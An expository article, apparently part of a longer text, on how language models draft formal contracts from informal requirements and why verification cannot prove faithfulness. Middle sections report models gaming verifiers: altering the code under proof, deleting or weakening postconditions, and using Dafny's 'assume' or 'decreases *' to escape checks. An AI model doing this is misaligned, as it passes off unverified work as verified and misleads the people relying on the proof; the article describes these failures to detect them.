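# Turning Informal Requirements into Formal Preconditions and Postconditions with Language Models

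## What are preconditions and postconditions, and how were they written before language models?

A precondition is a formal condition on the inputs that a program may assume to hold. A postcondition is a formal condition relating outputs to inputs that must hold when the program finishes. Together they make up the program's contract. A specification is any precise description of what a program should do, and a contract is one kind. Most programmers work from requirements, which are looser statements in ordinary language, such as a comment above a function or the text of a contest problem.

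A contract is useful because other software can process it. A testing tool can use it to tell legal inputs from illegal ones and right outputs from wrong ones. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification on all permitted inputs, has nothing to prove without one. Yet contracts are rare, which Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018), in *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*, attribute to developers' custom of routinely writing comments but seldom writing formal specifications. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now draft a contract from a requirement. This removes much of the labour, but the contract may not match what the person meant.

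### A search through a sorted list

Suppose a program receives a list of integers in ascending order and an integer k. It must return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or -1 if k does not occur. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to illustrate correct and incorrect contracts. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the correct answer is 1, since positions 2 and 3 also hold 20 but come later. For k = 24, it is -1.

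The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that either the result is -1 and k occurs nowhere in the list, or the result is a valid position that holds k and no earlier position holds k. In notation close to that of Dafny, a programming language with contracts in its syntax, this becomes:

```
method Leftmost(a: seq<int>, k: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
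  ensures  (r == -1 && forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] != k)
        || (0 <= r < |a| && a[r] == k
            && forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> a[i] != k)
```

`requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. `|a|` is the length of the list, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", and `==>` means "implies". The quantifier `forall` means that a condition holds for every value in some range, and the quantifier `exists` means that it holds for at least one. The `requires` line therefore means that for every two positions i and j in the list, with i before j, the element at i is at most the element at j. The two elements can be equal because the list may contain repeats.

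A `forall` over an empty range is true, since nothing can break it. An empty list therefore counts as sorted, and -1 is the only correct answer for it. (The contest-style version in Agarwal and colleagues' paper excludes this case by limiting the length to between 1 and 200,000.)

A contract requires the caller to supply a sorted list and the program to return the right position. If the list isn't sorted, the contract doesn't restrict what the program does. Blasi and colleagues point out that a routine for binary search, the usual fast method for this job, may throw any exception or return a wrong answer on an unsorted array without being defective. The contract also doesn't specify a method, so a slow scan from left to right satisfies it just as well as binary search does.

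The wording of a requirement doesn't always make clear whether it is a precondition or a postcondition. In *Translating Natural Language Requirements to Formal Specifications*, Leong and Barbosa gave the sentence "The input arr should be sorted in descending order" to ChatGPT and to their own grammar-based translator. Both produced a correct formula for the ordering, but ChatGPT put it in a `requires` clause, as a precondition, and the other translator put it in an `ensures` clause, as a postcondition. ChatGPT's reading suits a function that searches the array, and the other suits one that sorts it.

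### Languages for contracts

Dafny has its own verifier, which checks each method against its clauses. Verus is a verification framework for the systems language Rust, in which programmers attach `requires` and `ensures` clauses to functions. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), programmers write the same two kinds of clause in specially marked Java comments, using `\result` for the method's return value. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing programs and mathematical statements together with proofs that a small trusted program checks. A contract in Lean is usually a theorem about a function.

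JML also has the keyword `\old`, which refers to a value before the method ran. A method that removes and returns the first element of a list needs `\old` in its postcondition, because the result must equal the element that was first before the call, and that element is no longer first when the method finishes. The search doesn't need `\old` because it changes nothing.

### Checking a contract and proving it

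Ordinary languages such as Python have no verifier built in, but a programmer can still write a contract as assertions, conditions that the computer evaluates as the program runs and that halt it when they are false:

```
assert all(a[i] <= a[i+1] for i in range(len(a) - 1))
r = leftmost(a, k)
assert (r == -1 and k not in a) or \
       (0 <= r < len(a) and a[r] == k and k not in a[:r])
```

These lines express the same contract as the Dafny version, since comparing each element with its neighbour is enough to show that the whole list is sorted. The two versions differ in the assurance they give. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes testing, which covers finitely many inputs, from run-time checks, which examine every execution in production but catch an error only when some input triggers it. A proof covers all possible inputs before the program runs.

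Run-time checks also slow a program down. On a list of 200,000 elements, binary search inspects about 18, while the first assertion may check the entire list. A programmer might therefore keep such a check for testing and switch it off afterwards.

To prove the contract, a verifier has to establish a statement about every input at once. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and p(x) the program's output on input x, the statement is

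for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, p(x)).

The verifier translates the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together. Verus uses the solver Z3. In effect, the solver searches for values that make the precondition true and the postcondition false. If it can show that no such values exist, the proof is complete. It may also stop without an answer, so a failed proof does not necessarily mean the program is wrong.

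Proving that a loop meets its postcondition requires a loop invariant, a condition that stays true from one round to the next. For example, binary search for the leftmost k in a sorted list keeps two markers, `lo`, initially at the start of the list, and `hi`, initially just past its end. It repeatedly looks at the element midway between them. If that element is smaller than k, `lo` moves just past it; otherwise `hi` moves onto it. The invariant is that every element before `lo` is smaller than k and every element from `hi` onwards is at least k. The proof that this stays true uses the precondition that the list is sorted, because only then does a middle element smaller than k imply that all the elements to its left are smaller than k too. When the markers meet, the element at that position is the leftmost k, or k is absent.

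The kind of assurance people want affects how they write contracts. Run-time checks need conditions that a computer can evaluate, such as a quantifier over a finite range of positions, which a loop can easily check. Languages with verifiers also allow conditions that a solver or a proof can handle but that have no obvious way to be computed. Lahiri accordingly separates "code contracts", which any mainstream language can check at run time, from "logical contracts", which need a verifier.

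### Earlier attempts at automatic translation

Researchers were already trying to have computers turn requirements into specifications almost fifty years ago. In *Informality in Program Specifications*, Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977; journal version 1978) studied software descriptions in natural language and concluded that they differ from formal ones mainly because the writer leaves things out and the reader fills them in from context. Their prototype listed possible completions for each gap and tried them in turn, backtracking whenever the resulting program broke a rule for well-formed programs, such as the rule that a program must produce data before using it. Where context allowed several readings, the design called for asking the user.

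Given a description of a system that routes messages to offices, the prototype made about 61 such decisions and got all but one right. The one error made the resulting program send out the edited text of each message, with the punctuation stripped, instead of the original. No rule about well-formed programs could catch this, because the program was well formed. Balzer and colleagues concluded that such a tool must show its assumptions to the user. They also reported that people had to bracket the input sentences by hand and supply a structural description of each application area, and that new examples kept exposing new problems. The prototype's output was also an abstract program, not a contract.

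Later researchers narrowed the task to comments in Java code, where programmers already label sentences about parameters, return values and exceptions with tags such as `@param`, `@return` and `@throws`. *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) narrowed it further, to comments about null, the value that stands for a missing object. If "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null", the tool inferred that passing null should cause an exception. It extracted 2,479 properties from seven projects with 97–100% accuracy. That accuracy depends partly on a convention, since "must not be null" could equally well be a precondition, which would allow the method to do anything when passed null. Tan and colleagues noted this ambiguity and chose the exception reading because it matched developers' intentions in the libraries they examined. They thought that only analyses confined to one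 domain were workable at the time.

Jdoctor, built by Blasi and colleagues, handled a wider range of comments. It parsed each comment into subjects and predicates, then matched these to code in stages. Fixed patterns turned "is positive" into `> 0`, similar spelling linked "the comparator" to a parameter of type `Comparator`, and a numerical measure of similarity in meaning linked "not found in the graph" to a method that tests containment. On 829 comments with hand-written answers, 92% of its translations were correct, and it recovered 83% of the expected ones. Both figures were lowest for comments about return values, the nearest thing to ordinary postconditions, at 71% and 69% respectively. Jdoctor could not translate "the sorted array" because checking order takes a loop, and it would have failed on the precondition of the search example for the same reason.

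Zhai, Shi and colleagues argued in *C2S* (2020) that hand-written patterns take a lot of work and still miss ordinary sentences such as "Returns the first element in this list". They built 3,547 pairs, each matching a comment from the standard Java library with an existing JML specification, and recorded which formal symbols tended to appear with which English words. For a new comment, C2S collected the symbols linked to its words, combined them into every grammatical specification it could build, and discarded those that failed when it ran the method on test cases. The team reports a precision of 96% (the share of generated specifications that were correct) and a recall of 91% (the share of expected specifications that C2S found), against 85% and 76% for Jdoctor on the same methods.

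In those figures, "correct" meant that a specification agreed with what the program does, because two developers from a panel of eight judged each one against the source code, with the comments as an aid, and the whole panel discussed any disagreement. The filtering step also needs working code, which is reasonable for documenting a mature library but makes it of little use for a program that nobody has written yet. Of the 511 test methods, 201 came from the same library that had supplied the vocabulary for C2S. The tool could not translate comments outside that vocabulary, such as one Zhai and colleagues mention about fetching the item a given number of places below the top of a stack without removing it.

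Jdoctor's results suggest that such approaches generalized poorly. Its recall on return-value comments was 69% in its makers' evaluation but 39% in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, even though the latter used a more lenient formula that left wrong translations out of the denominator. The two studies sampled different methods and judged them differently, so unfamiliar wording may account for only part of the drop. The broader criticism that these approaches generalize poorly is still well supported. Xie, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective are Large Language Models in Generating Software Specifications?*, give limited generalizability and manual effort as the reasons for trying language models on the same task.

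In an early test of language models on ten short requirements, ChatGPT produced four correct JML specifications, while Leong and Barbosa's grammar-based translator produced seven. ChatGPT generally got the meaning of the sentence right but made mistakes in the notation, such as calling an `isPrime` function that didn't exist or mentioning the result in a precondition, which JML forbids. The grammar-based translator misrepresented the meaning of two sentences containing "if and only if" and generated no JML for them. Ten sentences are too few to rank the methods, but the errors show a practical difference between them. A verifier reports mistakes in notation at once, whereas a specialist has to extend the grammar when it can't handle a sentence.

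### Two names for the task

Researchers often call this kind of translation "autoformalization". The term usually refers to having a machine turn ordinary mathematical prose into formal logic, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues did with language models in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). Agarwal and colleagues extend the term to programs, calling the task "specification autoformalization".

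Lahiri prefers the term "intent formalization" and treats it as a separate problem from autoformalization, which he says starts from a complete text and aims at full fidelity to it. People asking for software rarely supply a complete text. In his example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated number removed. The request describes both wishes accurately enough by everyday standards, so fidelity to its words can't settle which one the user means. Intent formalization can also stop short of a full contract, since a single test that settles the most likely misunderstanding may be more useful to the user than a page of logic.

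If the text is complete, any departure from it is a mistake that a careful reader can point out. The translator of an incomplete text has to make choices, and only the person who made the request can say whether they were good ones. In practice, requirements vary in how complete they are. The contest problem about the sorted list specifies which occurrence to return and what to do when there is none. A colleague would more likely ask for "a function that finds k in a sorted list" and leave both questions open.

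## What makes a specification faithful, and why can no proof show it?

A person who asks for a program can usually tell whether a particular pair of input and output is acceptable. In the sorted-list search, for example, if the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the output 1 is acceptable but 3 is not. All the acceptable pairs form a relation between inputs and outputs. We call this relation R_req because it is what the person intends the requirement to mean.

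A contract also describes a relation. Call this one R_con. It contains the pair (x, y) whenever the precondition P(x) and the postcondition Q(x, y) are both true. Agarwal and colleagues define a specification as faithful when the two relations are equal:

R_con = R_req.

The definition uses relations because a requirement may allow several outputs for one input. Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) gives the example of a program that must find the elements two arrays share. If these are 4 and 5, either order is equally good, so a faithful contract has to accept both [4, 5] and [5, 4].

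When a text is ambiguous, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended relation by the reading the user has in mind. The same contract for "remove duplicates" can therefore be faithful for one user and unfaithful for another who typed the same words.

It helps to judge the precondition and postcondition separately. The precondition should accept exactly the valid inputs, and for each valid input the postcondition should accept exactly the right outputs. This is slightly stricter than requiring the relations to be equal. For example, a precondition might allow unsorted lists while the postcondition rejects every output for them. The unsorted lists add no pairs to R_con, so the relations can still be equal. But no program can meet this contract, because a program that receives an unsorted list has to return something.

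### Four faulty contracts for one search

Agarwal and colleagues give four faulty contracts for the search, each with a single mistake in one clause.

One contract has a postcondition that is too permissive, because it accepts any position holding k when the requirement asks for the leftmost. Suppose a binary search stops as soon as it finds k. Given k = 20 and the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it checks the middle element first and returns 2, although the right answer is 1. A verifier can prove that this program meets the contract, since position 2 does hold 20.

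Another specification has the right postcondition, but its precondition is too restrictive. It requires every element to be strictly larger than the one before it, which excludes lists with repeats. The careless binary search also satisfies this specification, because k occurs at most once in a strictly increasing list, so any occurrence is the leftmost one. The proof doesn't have to cover the lists on which the program fails.

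A third contract is too restrictive because its postcondition accepts only positions in the list, never -1. When k = 24, no output satisfies it, so a correct program that returns -1 fails verification.

In the remaining contract, the precondition checks only that the list has the stated length. This is too permissive because it allows the unsorted list 3, 2, 3. When the correct binary search looks for 2 in that list, it moves its upper marker to position 1 and then to position 0, finds a 3 there and returns -1, even though 2 is at position 1. The verifier will report a violation, but on an input that no caller was supposed to supply. A slow scan from left to right would pass because it also works on unsorted lists. A precondition that is too permissive makes the programmer's job harder than necessary, but a program that meets the contract is also correct on the valid inputs.

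So the two clauses behave in opposite ways. A postcondition lets bugs through when it accepts too much, and a precondition lets bugs through when it accepts too little. The reason is visible in the statement that the verifier has to prove, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, p(x)) for all x. Making Q true less often makes the statement harder to prove. Making P true less often makes it easier, because an implication holds automatically wherever its left side is false. (For code that calls the program and relies on the contract, the consequences are the other way round.)

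A contract can be wrong in both its precondition and its postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition allows only characters between `A` and `z` in the standard character table, which excludes valid inputs such as `+` and `~`. The postcondition applies only when the input is a lowercase letter, and it requires only that the result be some capital letter. OpenJML, a verifier for JML, accepted the method with this contract. It would also have to accept a method that returned `A` for every character, since that method satisfies the same contract. Repairing the contract requires loosening the precondition and tightening the postcondition.

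Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, discuss a case where the two mistakes have different effects. The task is to find the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not itself prime. An earlier method asked a model only for a postcondition, and the model wrote one requiring a prime that divides n. It omitted "largest", so for n = 12 the postcondition accepts 2 as well as 3. The contract also had no precondition, so CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which Python assertions fail, reported a bug at n = 1 in a correct program.

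### The conflict over "soundness" and "completeness"

Most papers use "sound" and "complete" for the two halves of faithfulness, but they disagree about which term names which half. Dai and colleagues discuss a task in which the program must return the last position whose element is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. One generated formula accepts the right answer for every list but also always accepts -1. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it accepts both the correct answer, 1, and -1. Dai and colleagues call this formula complete because it accepts every intended answer, and unsound because it also accepts unintended ones. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, so by his definitions the same formula is sound and incomplete.

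Both definitions of "unsound" are reasonable because they suit different uses. Someone who plans to prove programs correct will call a specification unsound if an incorrect program can be proved to satisfy it, while someone who plans to use a postcondition to detect bugs will call it unsound if it flags correct code.

Richter and Wehrheim define the terms by their consequences. They call a contract sound if every violation points to a real bug, which means that the precondition must accept only valid inputs and the postcondition must accept the right output for them. They call it complete if every buggy program violates it somewhere. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues about preconditions and contradicts them about postconditions. Misu and colleagues use "correct" for a clause that accepts everything valid and "complete" for one that rejects everything invalid, whichever clause it is.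 The result is that four simple faults have very different names:

| Fault | Effect when checking a program | Agarwal and colleagues | Richter and Wehrheim | Misu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too restrictive | Missed bugs | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incorrect |
| Precondition too permissive | False alarms | Unsound | Unsound | Incomplete |
| Postcondition too restrictive | False alarms | Incomplete | Unsound | Incorrect |
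| Postcondition too permissive | Missed bugs | Unsound | Incomplete | Incomplete |

Papers can define "soundness" differently, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing soundness figures from different papers. Describing each clause as "too permissive" or "too restrictive" avoids this problem.

### Why a proof can't settle the question

When a verifier succeeds, it has proved a statement about P, Q and the program p. R_req does not occur in that statement. To prove the contract faithful, it would have to prove something else:

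for all x and y: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇔ (x, y) is in R_req.

No solver can check this, because its right-hand side, R_req, is whatever the person had in mind, not a formula. Writing it down as a formula would produce a second specification, and we could just as reasonably ask whether that one matched what the person had in mind. Dai and colleagues likewise say that a solver can compare two formulas but not a formula with a requirement, whose meaning only the user knows.

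The extreme case is the postcondition `ensures true`, which every terminating program satisfies, including one that returns 7 for every input. Verifiers accept both this and the precondition `requires false`, which is just as trivial because it allows no inputs and so leaves nothing to prove.

Trivial contracts occur in practice. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 JML specifications that OpenJML had verified, most of them from language models and a few from two older tools. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of those cases, the output was only the original method, with no JML. In another 840 cases, the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so the proof was about a different program. The models were specifying existing code rather than translating written requirements, but their success rate would have been just as inflated on requirements if verification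 had been the only test.

Some contracts look substantial but are nearly trivial. For a function that returns the shared elements of two arrays, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to occur twice. Researchers who reviewed it by hand labelled it "strong". But as Lahiri points out, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the postcondition doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

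A proof may fail because of the specification, the program or the prover. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell which is at fault when one system handles all three.

### An argument from 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that because a requirement is informal and a program is formal, the transition between them must be informal. Writing a contract first moves this transition earlier, between the requirement and the contract, and leaves only formal steps after it.

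"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" opens with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asked how anyone proposing a precise definition of logical correctness would show that it was the same as his own vague intuitive feeling for it, and added that intuition was the final authority. The same difficulty therefore arises outside software, whenever someone replaces an idea with a definition.

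Perlis later put the point into one sentence, number 102 in his *Epigrams on Programming* (1982): "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A language model is a computer program that turns English into Dafny, but it is not a clear counterexample, because it starts from a string of characters, which is already a formal object. The informal part is what the writer meant by the string. A model may well produce a contract that matches this meaning, as a person may. The epigram is more plausible if it means that no formal procedure can certify the match.

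De Millo and colleagues did not use this argument against verification. They only wondered how supporters of verification fitted the informal step into their view. Their main objection was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, rework it and use the result, and nobody would do that with 20,000 lines of machine-checked logic. They concluded that verification was bound to fail. The paper still provokes disagreement. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis chose it for an anthology of classic computer science papers, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

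The point about the informal step holds whether or not that forecast is right. Even a fast, automatic and entirely reliable verifier would prove only that the code satisfies the given contract.

De Millo and colleagues also held that agreement between a program and its specification, and so a proof of that agreement, has value only if people derived the two independently. When a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in view or change the specification to suit the program, so the two are no longer independent accounts of what someone wanted.

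A language model that writes both a program and its specification can make the same mistake in each. Lahiri examined a collection of Dafny programs and specifications written by GPT-4 and other models, in which the researchers had kept only the pairs for which the proof succeeded. One task was to remove every copy of any repeated number from a list, but GPT-4's specification required keeping one copy. The proof could not reveal this mistake, because a program based on the same misreading meets the specification.

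A requirement written in a restricted English, where rules give each sentence an exact meaning, is already a specification, even if it looks like English. Leong and Barbosa's grammar-based translator is a step toward such a language. A proof could in principle show that such a translator follows its rules without error, but not that the writer meant what the rules assign to the sentence. Their translator's trouble with "if and only if" shows that the two can differ.

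### Comparing the contract with a trusted reference

If a reference solution is available, meaning a program or specification that people already trust, a proof can relate the new specification to it, because both are formal.

Richter and Wehrheim do this with a reference program and a reference precondition for each task. They ask a verifier to prove that whenever the generated precondition accepts an input, the reference precondition also accepts it and the reference program's output satisfies the generated postcondition. A successful proof rules out both kinds of false alarm on all inputs, which no set of tests could do. Their definition for missed bugs refers to every possible program, which they consider infeasible to check, so they use a collection of buggy programs as an approximation.

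A proof that the contract agrees with the reference shows that the contract is faithful only if the reference is faithful too, and the reference can contain simple mistakes. When Lahiri checked the collection of Dafny specifications against its own test cases, specifications that reviewers had labelled "strong" failed on three tasks because the researchers had miscopied the expected outputs. They had written 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5, and 31 instead of 32 in another task. These errors were in test cases rather than whole programs, but the test cases were being used as the reference.

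A reference program can also be too specific, because it returns one output for each input even where the requirement allows several. If the reference for shared elements returns 4, 5, then a program that returns 5, 4 counts as buggy under Richter and Wehrheim's definition, and a faithful contract counts as incomplete because it accepts that program. A contract that required the reference's order would score better but be less faithful. A reference specification avoids this problem because it can allow several outputs for one input, but Agarwal and colleagues note that experts have to write one for each problem, which is expensive. A plain equivalence test is also crude because, as Lahiri objects, it gives the same result for `ensures true` and for a specification that misses one detail.

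The question is now whether the reference is faithful, rather than the contract. Proving that would take another reference, so at some point somebody has to judge a reference faithful without proof. This can still be worthwhile if the reference is easier to judge than the contract. For example, most programmers would be more confident in a few lines of code that scan from left to right and return the first k they find than in a page of quantifiers.

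The reference can show that a specification is faithful in one situation, when the existing program is itself the requirement, quirks included. A company may, for example, want a faster version of the program, or a translation into another language, with exactly the same behaviour. Because this requirement is already formal, a proof of equivalence is enough. The argument of De Millo and colleagues applies to requirements that exist only in words or in someone's head, which includes most requests for new software.

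### What indirect evidence can do

Without a proof of faithfulness, people can still look for evidence, some of it from the contract alone. A solver can check whether the precondition accepts any input, which exposes `requires false`. It can also look for an accepted input for which no output satisfies the postcondition. That would expose the search contract that forbids -1, which can't be what anyone wanted because no program can satisfy it. The other three faulty contracts would pass both checks because each describes a sensible search: for any occurrence, for the leftmost occurrence in a list without repeats, or for the leftmost occurrence in an unsorted list. Only someone who knows what the requirement meant can tell that these are the wrong searches.

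That person can supply examples, and one correct example can refute a contract. If the person says that -1 is the correct output for k = 24 and the postcondition rejects it, then R_con and R_req differ. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds of example: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Each kind exposes one of the four faults.

Examples that a contract passes are weaker evidence, because they cover finitely many input-output pairs of a relation that may be infinite. An example is stronger evidence if a faulty contract would have been likely to fail it. People tend to think first of examples like the list 10, 20, 30 with k = 20 and the output 1. The correct contract and all four faulty ones accept this example, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with the wrong output 3 is more informative, because the contract that allows any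 occurrence wrongly accepts it.

A successful verification is no evidence against `ensures true`, which any terminating program satisfies. If someone wrote the program from the requirement without seeing the contract, a successful proof does raise confidence that the postcondition is not too restrictive, since a postcondition that rejected correct answers would probably have made the proof fail.

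## How do language models turn a requirement into a specification?

The simplest method uses a single prompt containing a function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and outputs) and its docstring, the comment that describes what the function does. The model returns an assertion about the function's output, and no tool checks that assertion. NL2Postcond, a method that Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues published in 2024, works this way.

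Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, ran NL2Postcond on contest problems. One problem gives the corners of two squares, one of them tilted by 45 degrees, and asks for YES if they share at least one point and NO otherwise. The model wrote:

```
assert result.upper() in {"YES", "NO"}
```

This checks only that the answer is one of the two permitted words. A program that always answers YES satisfies it.

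NL2Postcond has a detailed prompt for generating an assertion that covers the whole requirement, and a simple prompt for generating a simple assertion that covers some aspect of it. Lee and Heo tested both on 127 problems. They counted an assertion as too restrictive if it rejected a correct output, and as too permissive if it accepted at least half of a set of probably incorrect ones. With the detailed prompt, 61 assertions were too restrictive but not too permissive, and 24 had neither fault. With the simple prompt, 62 were too permissive but not too restrictive, and 21 had neither fault. Asking for more detail therefore mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

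### Repairing a draft with error messages

In a repair loop, the model drafts a specification, a compiler or verifier checks it, and any error messages go back to the model with a request for a new version.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, measured how much it helps to have models repair their earlier attempts. They stripped 110 Dafny programs down to the code, comments and some tests, then had models supply the contracts, loop invariants and any "proof helpers" (extra assertions or lemmas that guide the verifier). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run side by side, solved 57.3% of the programs with five independent attempts per program. When each attempt after the first was a repair of the one before, they solved 94.5% with five attempts and 98.2% with eight. The older GPT-4 improved only from 29.1% to 30.9% over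 five attempts.

Much of the difficulty lay in the proofs. Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which programs succeeded, and its coefficients imply that each extra proof helper lowered the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 5% for each extra line of annotation in general. A verifier's error messages are well suited to this kind of problem because they show which step it could not prove.

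Repair loops that use verifier errors are less suited to improving a contract. If the verifier cannot prove a postcondition, the model can find the missing invariant, delete the postcondition, or add a precondition that excludes the inputs causing the problem. All three changes remove the error, but the last two are usually easier, so a loop that stops when the verifier reports no errors favors weak specifications.

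A verifier can accept a specification that poorly separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Houdini, an older tool without a language model, fills fixed templates with a method's variables to produce many candidate clauses, then deletes every clause that the verifier refutes. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) ran Houdini on 120 Java methods, and OpenJML accepted its specifications for 86.7% of them. Only 2% of the methods had a meaningful specification, defined as one whose postcondition accepts at least half of the correct outputs and rejects at least half of the deliberately altered ones. For SpecGen, which prompts a language model and repairs its answers, OpenJML accepted specifications for 54% of the methods, and 24% of the methods had a meaningful one.

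Optimizing the prompts for verifier acceptance didn't solve this. Misu and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimizer that gave each specification a score of 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.3 if it had one verification error, 0.1 if it had several, and 0 if it had a syntax error. `ensures true` therefore scores higher than a precise contract with one unproved clause. The optimizer raised acceptance for the plainest prompt from 39.8% to 46.6% on the easier of two benchmarks, but every gain on the harder one was below one percentage point.

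A model can also get rid of a verification error by changing the program. Many tools ask the model to return the whole annotated file, so it can change a line of code to fit its specification. The verifier then checks only the altered code. Misu and colleagues point out that existing tools for generating JML don't check for such changes. A tool can detect them by stripping the annotations from the reply and comparing the remaining code with the original.

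Dafny allows subtler ways to evade verification. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, and `decreases *` switches off the check that a loop ends. A loop that never ends can't violate the postcondition because the program never reaches it. Faria and colleagues forbid both in their prompts, along with deleting test assertions, but still recommend that a person inspect the result.

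Another remedy is to give the model better feedback. Misu and colleagues' system, VeriAct, first uses OpenJML to verify the specification, then tests it on correct and altered outputs and reports the results to the model. In a typical useful round, OpenJML verified a postcondition, the tests showed that the postcondition also allowed altered outputs, and the model tightened it. With GPT-4o, this improved the share of meaningful specifications by 5% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one over the best optimized prompts. The same measures were used to guide the repairs and grade the results, so the improvement may be smaller by an independent measure.

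### Building the specification from the top down

Lee and Heo argue that a complete specification is often too much for a model to write in one step, and that a small error found at the end can ruin the whole specification. Their system, Expecto, writes an outline first and fills in the parts later. It takes a requirement and, if available, example inputs and outputs, and returns a specification in a language based on Dafny's.

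One of their examples concerns a rectangular depot of n × m cells, some of which contain walls. A bomb at cell (x, y) destroys all the walls in row x and column y. The program must say whether one bomb can destroy every wall and, if so, where to put it. Expecto produced this specification, shown here with shortened argument lists:

```
Spec:            if possible then ValidPos(x, y) && WipesAll(x, y)
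                 else forall r, c :: ValidPos(r, c) ==> !WipesAll(r, c)
ValidPos(r, c):  1 <= r <= n && 1 <= c <= m
WipesAll(r, c):  forall i, j :: IsWall(i, j) ==> i + 1 == r || j + 1 == c
IsWall(i, j):    0 <= i < n && 0 <= j < m && depot[i][j] == '*'
```

The model first wrote only `Spec`, which used the names `ValidPos` and `WipesAll`. It described each name in an English sentence but did not define it. Expecto then prompted the model to turn each description into a formal definition, one at a time. The definition of `WipesAll` introduced another description, `IsWall`, and the process ended when no English descriptions were left. The `+ 1` terms are there because rows and columns are numbered from 1 in the problem but from 0 in the stored grid.

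Expecto checks each new definition before the others exist. Suppose the model had wrongly defined `ValidPos` by counting from 0, as 0 ≤ r < n and 0 ≤ c < m. The problem statement includes an example with a single cell that contains a wall, for which the answer is that a bomb at (1, 1) works. Putting these values into the unfinished specification gives

(0 ≤ 1 < 1) ∧ (0 ≤ 1 < 1) ∧ WipesAll(1, 1).

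`WipesAll` has no definition yet, so the solver may treat it as true or false. The specification fails on the example either way, because 1 < 1 is false. No later definition could change that, so Expecto rejects the specification immediately and sends the failed example back to the model.

In general, a correct example must leave the unfinished specification satisfiable, and an incorrect example must leave the specification's negation satisfiable. Without examples, Expecto checks only that the specification is neither contradictory nor always true. This check is weak enough that the assertion about YES and NO would pass it, because that assertion rejects other words.

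Expecto also has the language model generate three candidates at each step, so that it doesn't depend on a single output. It continues with the candidate that has the fewest undefined parts and returns to another if it gets stuck.

Lee and Heo's results on the 127 contest problems, using GPT-4.1-mini in Expecto, show what each part contributes:

| Method | Neither fault | Too permissive | Too restrictive | Failed both checks |
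|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Postcond, detailed prompt | 24 | 17 | 61 | 25 |
| NL2Postcond, simple prompt | 21 | 62 | 26 | 18 |
| Whole specification at once, with repair | 26 | 11 | 2 | 88 |
| Top-down, one candidate per step | 43 | 71 | 8 | 5 |
| Top-down, three candidates (Expecto) | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |

Working from the top down nearly eliminated specifications that failed both checks, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in specifications that were too permissive. This is because Expecto returns an unfinished specification when the model can't define the remaining parts, and an unfinished specification accepts almost anything. Extra candidates gave Expecto more ways to finish. They also raised the number of model calls to about 27 per problem, compared with about 3.5 for writing everything at once.

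Expecto had three correct examples per problem while writing its specifications, which makes the comparison with NL2Postcond somewhat uneven. Without them, 40 of its specifications had neither fault, still well above NL2Postcond's 24. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 easier Python problems, Expecto produced 103 such specifications with the examples and 93 without. When it checked only notation and types, it produced 85, about the same as NL2Postcond's 86. The top-down method seems to help mainly on problems with several interlocking conditions.

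The incorrect outputs in this test came from shuffling the correct ones among different inputs. A shuffled output is often wildly wrong, so a specification that is slightly too permissive will usually still reject it. In a problem with yes-or-no answers, a shuffled output may be correct, which is one reason the test requires a specification to reject more than half of them rather than all. Expecto's results stayed fairly stable when Lee and Heo raised that threshold.

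A harder test used 501 Java methods connected with real bugs. A specification succeeded if it accepted every passing test and detected the bug. Expecto succeeded on 42 methods, compared with 6 and 14 for the two NL2Postcond prompts. Another 401 of Expecto's specifications accepted the passing tests but missed the bug.

### From a requirement to a Lean contract

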